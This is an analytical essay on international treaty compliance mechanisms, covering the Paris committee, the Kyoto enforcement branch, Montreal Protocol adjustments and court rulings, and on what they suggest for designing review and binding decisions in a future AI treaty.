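Under Article 15 of the Paris Agreement, the compliance committee must be "expert-based and facilitative in nature" and work in a "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It must also pay particular attention to each party's capabilities and circumstances. The parties settled the details in later decisions, mostly in 2018.

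The committee has twelve members, each with an alternate. Two come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. Governments nominate them, but they serve as individual experts. If they cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those present and voting can decide. One of the two co-chairs in 2025 and 2026 came from Saudi Arabia, which had protested against the way the Kyoto Protocol's parties set up their compliance system.

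The committee must open a case, without waiting for a complaint or for the party's consent, when a party has failed to do any of the following:

- communicate and maintain a national climate plan, formally a nationally determined contribution
- submit a mandatory report on its emissions, its progress or the support it gives to other countries
- take part in a session where other parties question it about its progress
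- for developed countries, submit information every two years on the climate finance they expect to provide.

A party can also refer itself, but it cannot bring a case against another party. This avoids the kind of accusations between rivals that damaged the INF Treaty. The secretariat can establish most of these failures by checking a list, which leaves little to dispute.

The committee has less power over what a document contains. It can look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reporting only if that country consents. By July 2026 it had 43 expert reviews of national reports to work from, but UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) shows that members were still discussing what should count as significant or persistent. The committee may not judge whether a plan is ambitious enough, settle disputes or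 impose penalties. It also had to remind governments that it could not change their deadlines, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). At most, it can recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact that a party has missed one of the listed duties.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee had its first heavy workload in 2025. Governments had to submit their first reports under the agreement's new reporting system by 31 December 2024 and new climate plans by 10 February 2025, and most missed the deadline for plans. In April 2025 the committee opened 171 cases over plans and 37 over reports.

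| End of meeting | Parties without a new climate plan | Parties missing a mandatory report |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

The governments' explanations fit Chayes and Chayes's theory. The UNFCCC report lists late or uncertain funding, gaps in emissions data, staff changes, slow procurement and armed conflict. Four countries consulted with the committee in autumn 2025, joined by international bodies that provide finance, technology or training where the country wanted them. The meetings were online because the committee had no money to meet in person. It later finished a guide to the help available.

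These explanations are not strong evidence, though, because a government that delayed its plan for political reasons would rather blame a lack of capacity, and the committee has no investigators to check. By autumn 2026 about 30 countries still had no new plan, including Argentina, Egypt and Vietnam, which had all managed to submit earlier ones.

It is also hard to tell how much the committee contributed to the improvement. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), from the American climate think tank C2ES, says the committee aided the submission of 106 plans and increased compliance significantly. The committee's own figures show that the number of missing plans fell by 126. But 75 of those 126 plans arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, around the time of the annual climate conference in Brazil, where a government without a plan could expect awkward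 questions anyway. Many governments would surely have submitted their late plans even without a letter from the committee. The committee probably sped up some submissions, and it gave countries that wanted help a place to ask for it.

Members struggled to agree on even mild publicity. By July 2026, 12 parties with missing documents had not answered any of the committee's messages. The UNFCCC recorded "divergent views" on whether to name them, and the committee put off the decision, as it had in March. In September it agreed to name countries that persistently failed to respond. Its annual report named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in a note, according to a Climate Home News story relayed by UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The other nine had apparently replied or submitted something by then. The prospect of publicity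 may have helped, but the committee had also invited all 12 to a consultation.

Anyone could already check a public registry to see which plans were missing, so the only new information in the note was that these three governments had ignored the committee's letters. The committee discusses individual countries in closed session, and only eleven observers registered for its July meeting. Publicity of this kind depends on journalists or campaigners to spread the information.

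An AI agreement could easily copy the automatic start. If every party had to report its largest training runs by a fixed date, a missing report could open a case against the United States or China as readily as against Senegal. But a committee with the same limits as the Paris committee could not check whether a report was true, which it would need to do if a party were suspected of breaching a compute limit.

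### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 23, governments are to "consult periodically" in a conference of the parties about how the convention is working, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the text, and can hold public hearings. Under Article 24, each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The conference decides the format and procedure for these reports.

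The Council of Europe says the conference determines how far parties are implementing the convention, which is a more demanding task than the consultation described in Article 23. The convention does not specify who would check parties' reports. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from a Berlin think tank, finds no clearly defined compliance mechanism and expects the conference to design one. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single reluctant party could hold out for a weak mechanism. GPPi also sees a dilemma for the first members, because strict reporting would improve compliance but could deter governments that have not yet joined.

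The negotiators had already narrowed what the conference can review:

- Private companies: parties must address the risks from companies' use of AI, but they can choose between applying the convention's main obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures".
- National security: parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.
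- National defence: the convention does not cover it.
- Research and development: the convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Under the first of these, every party must do something about the private sector and declare what it has chosen, so GPPi goes slightly too far in calling it an opt-in under which a state decides whether to cover companies at all. The declarations so far, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, differ a good deal. Norway will apply the obligations to companies directly, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The conference would therefore be comparing countries that had accepted different duties.

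For frontier AI, the exclusion of research matters most. Training happens before a system is available for use, so a dangerous training run could finish before the convention applied to it. A government could also invoke national security for a model it considered strategically important.

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union counts only towards the five, because it is not a member state. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

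Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, describes the convention as "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can say it supports the world's first binding AI treaty without immediately changing its own laws, because the text is broad and there is no working conference. Signing does have some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify.

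Portfolio suggests that ratification has been slow because domestic approval takes time and because governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually build shared expectations about how they should regulate AI. If the second reason is right, it weakens the claim that states readily accept non-binding scrutiny, since this conference could only make recommendations.

But the delay is not unusual enough to prove that the signatories wanted only to send a signal. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took two years and seven months to enter into force after it opened for signature. The AI convention would take as long if it entered into force in April 2027. Jimoh's description will be more convincing if several more years pass without ratifications, or if the first reports turn out to be empty.

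### Review without a treaty

Governments can also begin joint work on AI before they have a treaty. In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement is a political document that no parliament had to ratify. It commits members to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance, and to include countries at different stages of development.

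The network had run three joint testing exercises by the summer of 2025:

1. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test could change the result.
2. The second exercise covered two models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the grades that an AI system had given to the answers.
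3. The third tested AI agents, which can carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

A treaty's review body would depend on this work. When two institutes disagree about whether a model is dangerous, other governments need to know whether the test setup explains the difference. The first exercise showed that the setup can affect the results. Institutes that have already agreed on methods are better placed to resolve such a disagreement, and they could do this work without waiting for a treaty.

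The network has little authority. It tests models but does not examine whether governments keep their promises. It cannot demand access to a company's unreleased systems, so members depend on the access their own laws or agreements with developers provide. The first exercise used a model that anyone could download, so access was not an issue. China is not a member. Governments can also change the network's direction without consulting a legislature. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

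A closer precedent for reviewing states is the 2016 review in which the United States and China examined each other's fossil fuel subsidies under a voluntary arrangement of the G20, a group of large economies. Each government described its own subsidies, and a team that included officials from the other country examined the account and published a report. No treaty required the reviews, and neither government could impose anything on the other. Each government also chose which subsidies to report. Most of those the United States reported were tax breaks that only Congress could repeal, and Congress largely left them in place.

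The two governments could begin with something similar for AI, such as exchanging reports on how each supervises its largest developers. This would not amount to verification, but it would give officials practice asking and answering detailed questions before they have to do so in a crisis.

### When a state ignores the review

One objection is that a state can ignore a body that cannot bind it. North Korea did not answer the Paris committee's letters, and being named in a note to an annual report is unlikely to trouble its government. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time. It also did not attend its own review at the UN Human Rights Council in November 2025, although that review could have produced only recommendations.

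A state can also cooperate fully and still do very little. The Straits Times article *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports a UN estimate that the latest climate plans would cut global emissions by 6 per cent by 2035. Limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would take a cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels. Every country in that estimate had met its duty to submit a plan, and the Paris committee has no power to tell them that the plans are too weak. If an AI review checked only whether reports arrived on time, states could likewise pass it while their training runs kept getting larger.

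Supporters reply that a non-binding review can still have consequences if others act on it. In 1982, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed a memorandum, not a treaty, on inspecting foreign ships in their ports. The group now ranks countries as white, grey or black according to how often inspectors detain ships registered there. A country can ignore a poor ranking, but its ships will face more frequent inspections, and ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions. This gives shipowners a reason to register elsewhere or press the country to improve. EU law has since made much of the scheme compulsory for EU members, so the consequences no longer depend on the memorandum alone. The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews national controls on money laundering, also has no treaty of its own and relies on banks and other governments to respond to its findings.

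Aid can work in a similar way where a country lacks capacity. Donors could offer a weak AI regulator staff and testing equipment on condition that it opens its records to the review. Such incentives would have no effect on a country that needs neither the money nor the market.

Pressure has occasionally led a great power to comply. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. No international body could order the Soviet Union to remove it. The United States kept raising the violation and said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. It helped that the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty and that the radar was visible from space and not yet in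 operation. Even so, the dispute lasted six years, far longer than it takes to train an AI model.

Relying on outside consequences also puts the two arguments for non-binding review in tension. Governments are expected to accept deeper scrutiny because an adverse finding will do them little harm. If a bad report means losing chips, customers or aid, they have almost as much reason to resist the review as they would a binding ruling. In July 2026, the Paris committee's members could not agree even to name governments that had ignored their letters. A committee whose reports could lead to a country losing its chip supply would face far more resistance over what it could see and publish.

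## Whether a decision can bind states without a treaty amendment

A government that stood to lose its chip supply after a bad report could argue that it never agreed to obey whatever the other parties decide at a meeting. This defence is usually sound, because a decision by the conference of the parties creates a legal duty only if the treaty gives the conference that power. Implied powers may let a conference set up a committee, but it is much harder to argue that they let it impose new duties on a government that voted against them.

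Under Conclusion 11 of the International Law Commission's (2018) work on how later agreements and practice affect the reading of treaties, the legal effect of a conference decision depends "primarily on the treaty and any applicable rules of procedure". The conclusions are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) only takes note of them and brings them to governments' attention. But lawyers generally regard them as a careful statement of existing law.

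A decision without binding force can still have legal consequences. The International Law Commission warns against treating such decisions as mere political commitments, because they can affect what the treaty requires.

### How a decision can settle what a treaty means

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. A conference decision can contain such an agreement, even if the decision is not binding in itself. The International Law Commission gives several examples:

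| Treaty | Open question | What the parties decided |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Does the ban cover agents that harm only plants or animals? | Yes (1991) |
| London convention on dumping at sea | Does it cover putting radioactive waste under the seabed from a ship? | Yes (1990), and a 1993 amendment built on this |
| Montreal Protocol | Which countries count as outsiders for trade in certain ozone-depleting chemicals? | Those that had not accepted two particular amendments, with temporary exceptions (2003) |
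| Basel Convention | An amendment needs acceptance by three quarters of which parties? | Those that were parties when the conference adopted it (2011) |

The Basel decision had the largest practical effect. In 1995 the parties had adopted an amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries. The UN's lawyers would normally have counted acceptances against the current number of parties, which kept rising as more states joined. The parties agreed to count against the 1995 membership instead, which fixed the number of acceptances needed, and the ban entered into force in December 2019. Under the other method it would still have been dozens of acceptances short. The decision did not compel any state to accept the ban, and Japan stated on record that it agreed to this way of counting only for this case.

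The parties to a compute limit could use the same method to decide whether the limit covers computation used to adapt an existing model. They could not use it to cut the limit to a tenth, because a number leaves nothing to interpret. Under Conclusion 7, lawyers presume that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. According to the UN General Assembly's text, states have also not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice.

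The method also requires all the parties to agree. Consensus at a conference is not always enough, since it usually means only that nobody formally objected. Chairs have sometimes declared consensus despite an objection, as in Cancún in 2010, when the chair of the climate conference declared a set of decisions adopted by consensus while Bolivia was objecting from the floor. A government's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a response, but the International Law Commission notes that courts do not easily find that silence amounts to acceptance. Once the parties have agreed on a reading, a government cannot simply disown it, because the others are entitled to rely on it.

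### The whaling case

In 2010 Australia sued Japan over JARPA II, a programme under which Japan killed whales in the Antarctic. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan said it was doing this. Australia pointed out that the International Whaling Commission, where the convention's parties meet, had passed many resolutions urging governments to use non-lethal research methods.

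In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that the International Whaling Commission's resolutions were recommendations and did not bind Japan. A resolution could help to interpret the whaling convention if the members had adopted it by consensus or unanimously, but many had passed without Japan's support and so were not evidence that all the parties agreed. In the resolutions that Japan had supported, the commission asked governments to consider non-lethal methods but did not forbid killing whales when such methods were available.

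Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The Court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Commission, so Japan should have given "due regard" to recommendations to assess non-lethal methods. It found little evidence that Japan had done so when it designed the programme. This was one of several reasons the Court concluded that the permits were not for scientific research, a finding that the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* quotes.

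A government may reject a recommendation, but it may also have to show that it considered it seriously. If an AI treaty contained a duty to cooperate with its review body, a government that dismissed a request to delay a training run without examining the risk could be in breach, even though it had no duty to grant the delay. This would be a modest gain for the other parties, and they would need a court to enforce it. A government might also leave the treaty, as Japan did in 2019 when it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

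### What the Court said about climate conferences

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change, the International Court of Justice said that decisions of the climate conferences can create binding obligations "when the treaty so provides". It gave the example of Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement, under which governments that submit climate plans "shall provide" the information needed to understand them, in accordance with relevant decisions of the parties. The treaty creates this duty, and the decisions determine what information each government must provide.

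This is probably the easiest way to give a conference some binding power, because governments accept the duty when they ratify and leave only its details open. An AI treaty could require parties to report training runs by whatever method the conference adopts. If the conference later changed the method, every party would have to use the new one.

The Court also confirmed that decisions can guide interpretation when they express the parties' agreement. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and the Court relied on two decisions to conclude that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal. According to DLA Piper's *The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change and implications for COP30* (2025), the parties resolved in 2021 to pursue the 1.5°C limit, and in 2023 they encouraged one another to submit emission targets aligned with it.

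DLA Piper, a law firm, reads the opinion as confirming that conference decisions can create binding obligations, which is accurate only with the Court's condition attached. The two decisions affected how the Court understood duties already in the Paris Agreement, but they did not add a new one, and words like "encourage" would be an unusual way to create a duty. The Court similarly described later decisions under the climate convention as giving substance to the convention's obligations without modifying them.

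Officials often accept soft wording because they think it has no legal effect, but the opinion gives them a reason to read such wording more carefully. If the parties to an AI treaty recognised in a decision that a certain capability was too dangerous to develop, a court might later use that decision to interpret a general duty to prevent serious harm. A government that did not want this result could state its own reading when the conference adopted the decision, as Japan did over the Basel amendment.

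### Kyoto's penalties and the missing amendment

The Kyoto Protocol is the best test of whether penalties need binding force, because its parties let a committee impose tough penalties without following the procedure that would have made them binding. The protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, averaging 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels. It also created a market in which these countries could trade emission allowances (Wold, Hunter and Powers, *The Kyoto Protocol*, 2013).

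Article 18 required the parties to approve procedures for dealing with non-compliance at their first meeting. Any procedures "entailing binding consequences" had to be adopted by amendment. A government that expected to miss its target could then avoid the penalties by not ratifying the amendment.

Negotiators began work on the procedures in 1998, failed to agree on them in The Hague in 2000, and completed them in Marrakesh in 2001. By the time the parties held their first meeting, in Montreal in December 2005, only the legal form was in dispute. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment. Horner (2006), in *An Assessment of Montreal COP/MOP 1*, quotes reports from the negotiations that describe the other positions:

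- Japan and New Zealand opposed an amendment and preferred a more facilitative system.
- Canada warned that nobody could predict which countries would ratify it, and that the protocol could end up with two categories of parties.
- The European Union wanted to adopt the procedures by decision so that they could start work, and to consider an amendment afterwards. China, the African countries and the small island states also supported this order.

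The Saudi government had the better reading of Article 18. It had no emission target, so the penalties could not affect it, and as an oil exporter it stood to lose if the protocol worked. Supporters of the protocol feared that the amendment would delay the whole compliance system. When a government makes a correct legal argument for tactical reasons, other governments still have to decide whether following the proper procedure is worth the delay.

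The parties followed the European approach. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) contains the text that the meeting's president proposed. In it, the parties approved the procedures by decision, "without prejudice" to the question of an amendment, and asked a subsidiary body to examine that question so that they could decide it by their third meeting, in 2007.

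The parties did not decide on the proposal in 2007. According to the UNFCCC, it stayed with the subsidiary body until the Doha conference of November 2012, when the body recommended that the parties finish considering it. They did so without adopting an amendment, a few weeks before the first target period ended. By then, the committee had been applying the penalties for more than four years.

Horner, a lawyer hostile to the protocol, concluded in 2006 that the decision had turned mandatory penalties into discretionary ones. He was right that the parties had avoided Article 18, but the committee had much less discretion than he claimed, because under the procedures it "shall" apply a fixed penalty once it finds certain breaches.

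### How the Kyoto committee worked

The committee had two branches with ten members each, who served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The facilitative branch could give advice, arrange help and make recommendations. The enforcement branch, whose members needed legal experience, decided whether industrialised countries had met their obligations.

A country could raise a case about itself or another country, as could the expert teams that reviewed each industrialised country's emissions data. The expert teams mattered most. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, found that they also took over much of the facilitative branch's intended advisory work through informal contacts with governments. She considered this a weakness because small teams of technical experts were doing diplomatic work without the procedural safeguards that applied to the committee.

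Both branches tried to reach consensus and, failing that, could decide by a three-quarters majority of the members voting. The enforcement branch also needed separate majorities among its members from industrialised countries and its members from developing countries. It usually had four members from industrialised countries and six from developing ones, so two of the four could block a decision that the other eight supported. No government could veto a finding against itself, and a country's representative had to leave the room while the branch decided.

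The penalty depended on the breach:

| Breach | What the enforcement branch had to do |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rules for measuring or reporting emissions | Declare the breach and require a plan to correct it, normally within three months |
| Failing to meet the conditions for trading | Suspend the country's right to use the carbon markets |
| Exceeding the emission target | Deduct 1.3 times the excess from the next period's allowance, require a plan, and stop the country selling allowances |

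Suppose a country's emissions for 2008 to 2012 exceeded its allowances by 100 million tonnes. The branch would deduct 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period, reducing an allowance of 2,000 million tonnes to 1,870 million. Without the extra 30 million tonnes, a government would have lost nothing by postponing its cuts. Before any penalty applied, a country had 100 days after the final expert review to buy enough allowances to cover the gap.

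A country could appeal to the full conference only against a decision about its emission target, and only if it believed the branch had denied it a fair procedure. The decision stood during the appeal, and overturning it required a three-quarters majority of the parties voting.

The procedure was slow compared with the pace of AI development. A normal case with a hearing could take 35 weeks if everyone used the full time allowed. The faster track for trading rights took up to 14 weeks, longer than some large training runs.

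### The suspensions and Canada's withdrawal

Huggins lists eight countries whose cases the enforcement branch decided. Six lost their trading rights, all because of problems with emissions data or accounting.

| Country | Suspended | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 |
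| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 |

The other two countries kept their right to trade. Slovakia's breach did not affect its eligibility. Canada's case concerned a missing register of allowances, but it had one running before the branch ruled.

Croatia, which resisted longest, wanted to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions because, as part of Yugoslavia, it had used electricity from power plants in other republics. The addition would have given it a larger allowance. The conference of the parties to the climate convention had approved it in 2006, but the enforcement branch, which the parties had also created by decision, held that this approval could not change how the Kyoto Protocol calculated allowances. Croatia appealed, withdrew the appeal in 2011, and recalculated its figures without the additional tonnes.

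Canada avoided a penalty by leaving the protocol. Its target was 6 per cent below 1990 levels, and its emissions were far above that. In December 2011 its environment minister said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for foreign allowances, and the government gave notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, so the branch could not rule on Canada's emissions.

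An amendment probably would not have kept Canada in. The protocol let any party leave on a year's notice, and Canada could also have declined to ratify the amendment. The penalty also put little pressure on countries that stayed. The branch would deduct the excess from a future allowance, but each country could negotiate its future target, and Japan and Russia refused to take one on for the second period. The branch never applied the 1.3 deduction to any country.

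### Why the suspensions worked without binding force

The six suspended countries all corrected their data or their accounts, although the parties had never made the penalties binding in the way Article 18 required. The market in allowances seems to explain much of their compliance. Suspension worked without a government's cooperation, because the UN climate secretariat ran an electronic log that checked every international transfer of allowances and rejected those from ineligible countries. Buyers could also see which sellers had lost their rights.

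Those rights were valuable to several of the suspended countries. Emissions in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had collapsed along with heavy industry after 1990, leaving them with large surpluses of allowances to sell. Repairing an emissions inventory mainly takes staff and better statistics, and costs far less than a country can earn from selling millions of tonnes of allowances. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a suspension would persuade a government to do something expensive. Canada, which would have had to buy allowances on a large scale, withdrew from the protocol.

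The suspensions also had a firmer legal basis than the rest of the system. Article 17 of the protocol required the parties to define the rules for emissions trading, so they had a good argument that they could also set conditions on the right to trade and suspend it without relying on Article 18. The 1.3 deduction was harder to justify because it would have cut the allowance that a government had negotiated and its parliament had ratified.

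An AI agreement could use this difference by creating a shared benefit, such as a licence to import advanced chips from other parties. A decision could then set conditions for keeping that benefit more easily than it could add a duty to close a data centre. Suppliers would have to check the licence before each shipment, as the climate secretariat's log checked each transfer. As with Belfield's proposed certificates, a country that made its own chips would lose little by going without the licence.

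### Treaties that let the parties change the rules

Some treaties allow a meeting of the parties to change binding obligations without ratification. Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can make "adjustments", which tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical that the protocol already controls. A proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

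The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. No parliament had to ratify either change. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier to reach.

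Adjustments cannot add a chemical to the protocol. To control HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and contribute to global warming, the parties needed the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the countries that accept it. So governments have given up their individual veto over how fast to phase out a chemical, but each still decides whether to accept controls on a new one.

Tacit acceptance lets a government avoid being bound by an amendment if it objects in time. The 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea introduced this procedure after amendments to its 1960 predecessor had stalled. Those amendments needed express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none adopted before 1974 had entered into force by then. Under the 1974 convention, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to most of the technical rules. The change then binds every party that has not objected by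 a deadline, unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

This procedure can be fast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments negotiated new security rules for ships and ports and adopted them in December 2002. The rules took effect in July 2004. A government that objects gains little, because foreign ports can still require its ships to meet the standard.

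The whaling convention has a similar rule for its schedule of catch limits, which is binding, unlike the resolutions in the Australian case. In 1982 the members amended the schedule to set commercial catch limits to zero. Norway objected in time and still hunts whales commercially.

| | Montreal adjustment | Ship safety rules | Whaling schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority if consensus fails | Two thirds, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Two thirds | Three quarters |
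| Shortest normal wait | 6 months after notice | 18 months after notice | 90 days after notice |
| Can one party opt out? | No | Yes, by objecting in time | Yes, by objecting in time |

A compute limit would probably need the Montreal rule, which has no opt-out. With an opt-out, the government most eager to train larger systems could keep the old limit while others accepted a stricter one, and those others might then withdraw their acceptance. But under the Montreal rule, great powers would have to accept that others can outvote them. The draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It allows parties to be outvoted on the compute limit, but its 90-day rule for amending the main text lets any party block a change.

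The ozone parties made their rule acceptable partly by limiting what it covered. A government that ratified the original protocol knew which chemicals adjustments could cover and that the parties had to base them on assessments by expert panels. States might be more willing to accept binding changes to a compute limit if the treaty fixed a range within which the limit could move, but a range narrow enough to reassure governments could be too narrow for a technology that changes this quickly.

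### International decisions in American courts

Even when a decision binds the United States, a federal court might not enforce it. This matters for AI because the parties to a treaty would be governments, while companies train most frontier models. If domestic law doesn't incorporate the decision, a company can usually ignore it without breaking any law.

The leading American case on treaty conferences concerned the Montreal Protocol. The protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties decided how much the United States could use and asked it to take account of existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency under the Clean Air Act, which implements the protocol,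 arguing that the agency had allowed more than the decision permitted.

In NRDC v. EPA (2006), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the claim that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were binding law in the United States. It regarded the decisions as political commitments made after ratification, which governments enforce through negotiation. Congress had written the protocol into American law, but not every later decision under it. The judges also thought that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have given an international body the power to make American law.

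The case involved exemptions, not an adjustment under Article 2(9), so it does not show how a court would treat a decision that the protocol expressly makes binding. Congress had largely avoided that question through the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out rules if the parties to the protocol adopt a faster schedule. American companies must then obey the agency's rule, and a court can enforce it without deciding whether the international decision is law.

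Two years later, the Supreme Court considered a decision that undoubtedly bound the United States. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had learned of his right to contact his consulate only after his conviction. In 2004 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of Medellín and fifty other Mexicans. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's rulings in cases to which it is a party, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with this one.

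In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but held by six votes to three that Texas courts did not have to give the ruling effect. It read the words "undertakes to comply" as a promise that the government would act in future, which would require Congress to pass a law. It also held that the president alone could not turn the ruling into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

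Under the two cases, an international order to stop an AI training run would probably have no direct effect on an American company. The president might have other powers to stop the run, such as the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June. But those powers depend on American statutes, and a company could challenge their use in court. A president who wanted the run to continue could also choose not to use them.

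### How the European Union handles conference decisions

European Union law is more open to international decisions. Agreements the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states. Since its 1990 Sevince judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has held that decisions of a body set up by such an agreement can also form part of EU law if they are directly connected with the agreement. Individuals can rely on these decisions in national courts if the wording is clear and governments don't need to adopt further measures to apply them.

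Because a decision can have these effects, the Union controls what its representatives agree to. Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies when a body set up by an agreement is about to adopt an act with legal effects. The European Commission normally proposes a position, the Council of national ministers adopts it, usually by qualified majority, and the Union's representatives must follow it. The European Parliament has a right to be informed but does not vote on the position.

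The phrase "legal effects" covers more than binding decisions. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 218(9) applied to winemaking recommendations from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine because EU legislation used them as a standard, even though they did not bind anyone under international law. The same reasoning could apply to technical guidance on AI if the EU's AI Act referred to it.

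The procedure has an exception for acts that supplement or amend an agreement's institutional framework, which must go through the fuller process for concluding agreements. A decision to create a powerful compliance body might fall under this exception, which could give the European Parliament a larger role. This could matter for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Union has already ratified, because the convention's conference still has to design its compliance arrangements.

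The Dutch constitution lets some decisions of international institutions bind people directly after publication. In the United Kingdom, a treaty generally needs an act of Parliament before it changes anyone's rights. China's constitution does not settle how treaties apply in domestic law, and the government usually relies on separate legislation. A decision by an AI treaty's conference could therefore bind all the parties on the same day but take legal effect for their companies at different times.

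### The wording that makes a decision binding

A decision can bind states only if the treaty gives a named body the power to take that type of decision and provides that the result binds all parties. A general power to take decisions "necessary to promote" the treaty's implementation, like the one in the climate convention, is unlikely to be enough. The treaty also needs a voting rule, a date on which changes take effect, and a rule on whether a party that objects can opt out. If the parties want decisions to bind only on details, they can follow the Paris Agreement's simpler approach and include an obligation to act in accordance with later decisions.

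Negotiators also have to check that no other clause takes the power away. Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol took it away by requiring an amendment for binding penalties, and the parties then spent seven years discussing an amendment they never adopted. If an AI treaty allowed its conference to suspend chip licences, but a separate clause required an amendment for all "binding consequences", every suspended government would have a reason to dispute the suspension.

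Each party needs a domestic law that ties companies' duties to the treaty's current rules. The law could require a regulator to lower the domestic compute limit within, say, 60 days of a decision by the parties, and make training licences subject to later changes. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by setting the lowest limit the regulator may impose without further legislation. A treaty can oblige the parties to pass such laws before it enters into force for them, but it cannot stop a legislature from repealing them. If Congress repealed its law, an American company could lawfully exceed a limit that still bound the United States.

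## Whether binding powers change what states do

Lawyers can work out whether a decision binds a state, but not whether the state changes its behavior as a result. Political scientists have studied that question for decades, but their evidence is hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. A government that has already given up a practice has good reason to sign a treaty against it, and it then counts as complying even though the treaty didn't cause the change.

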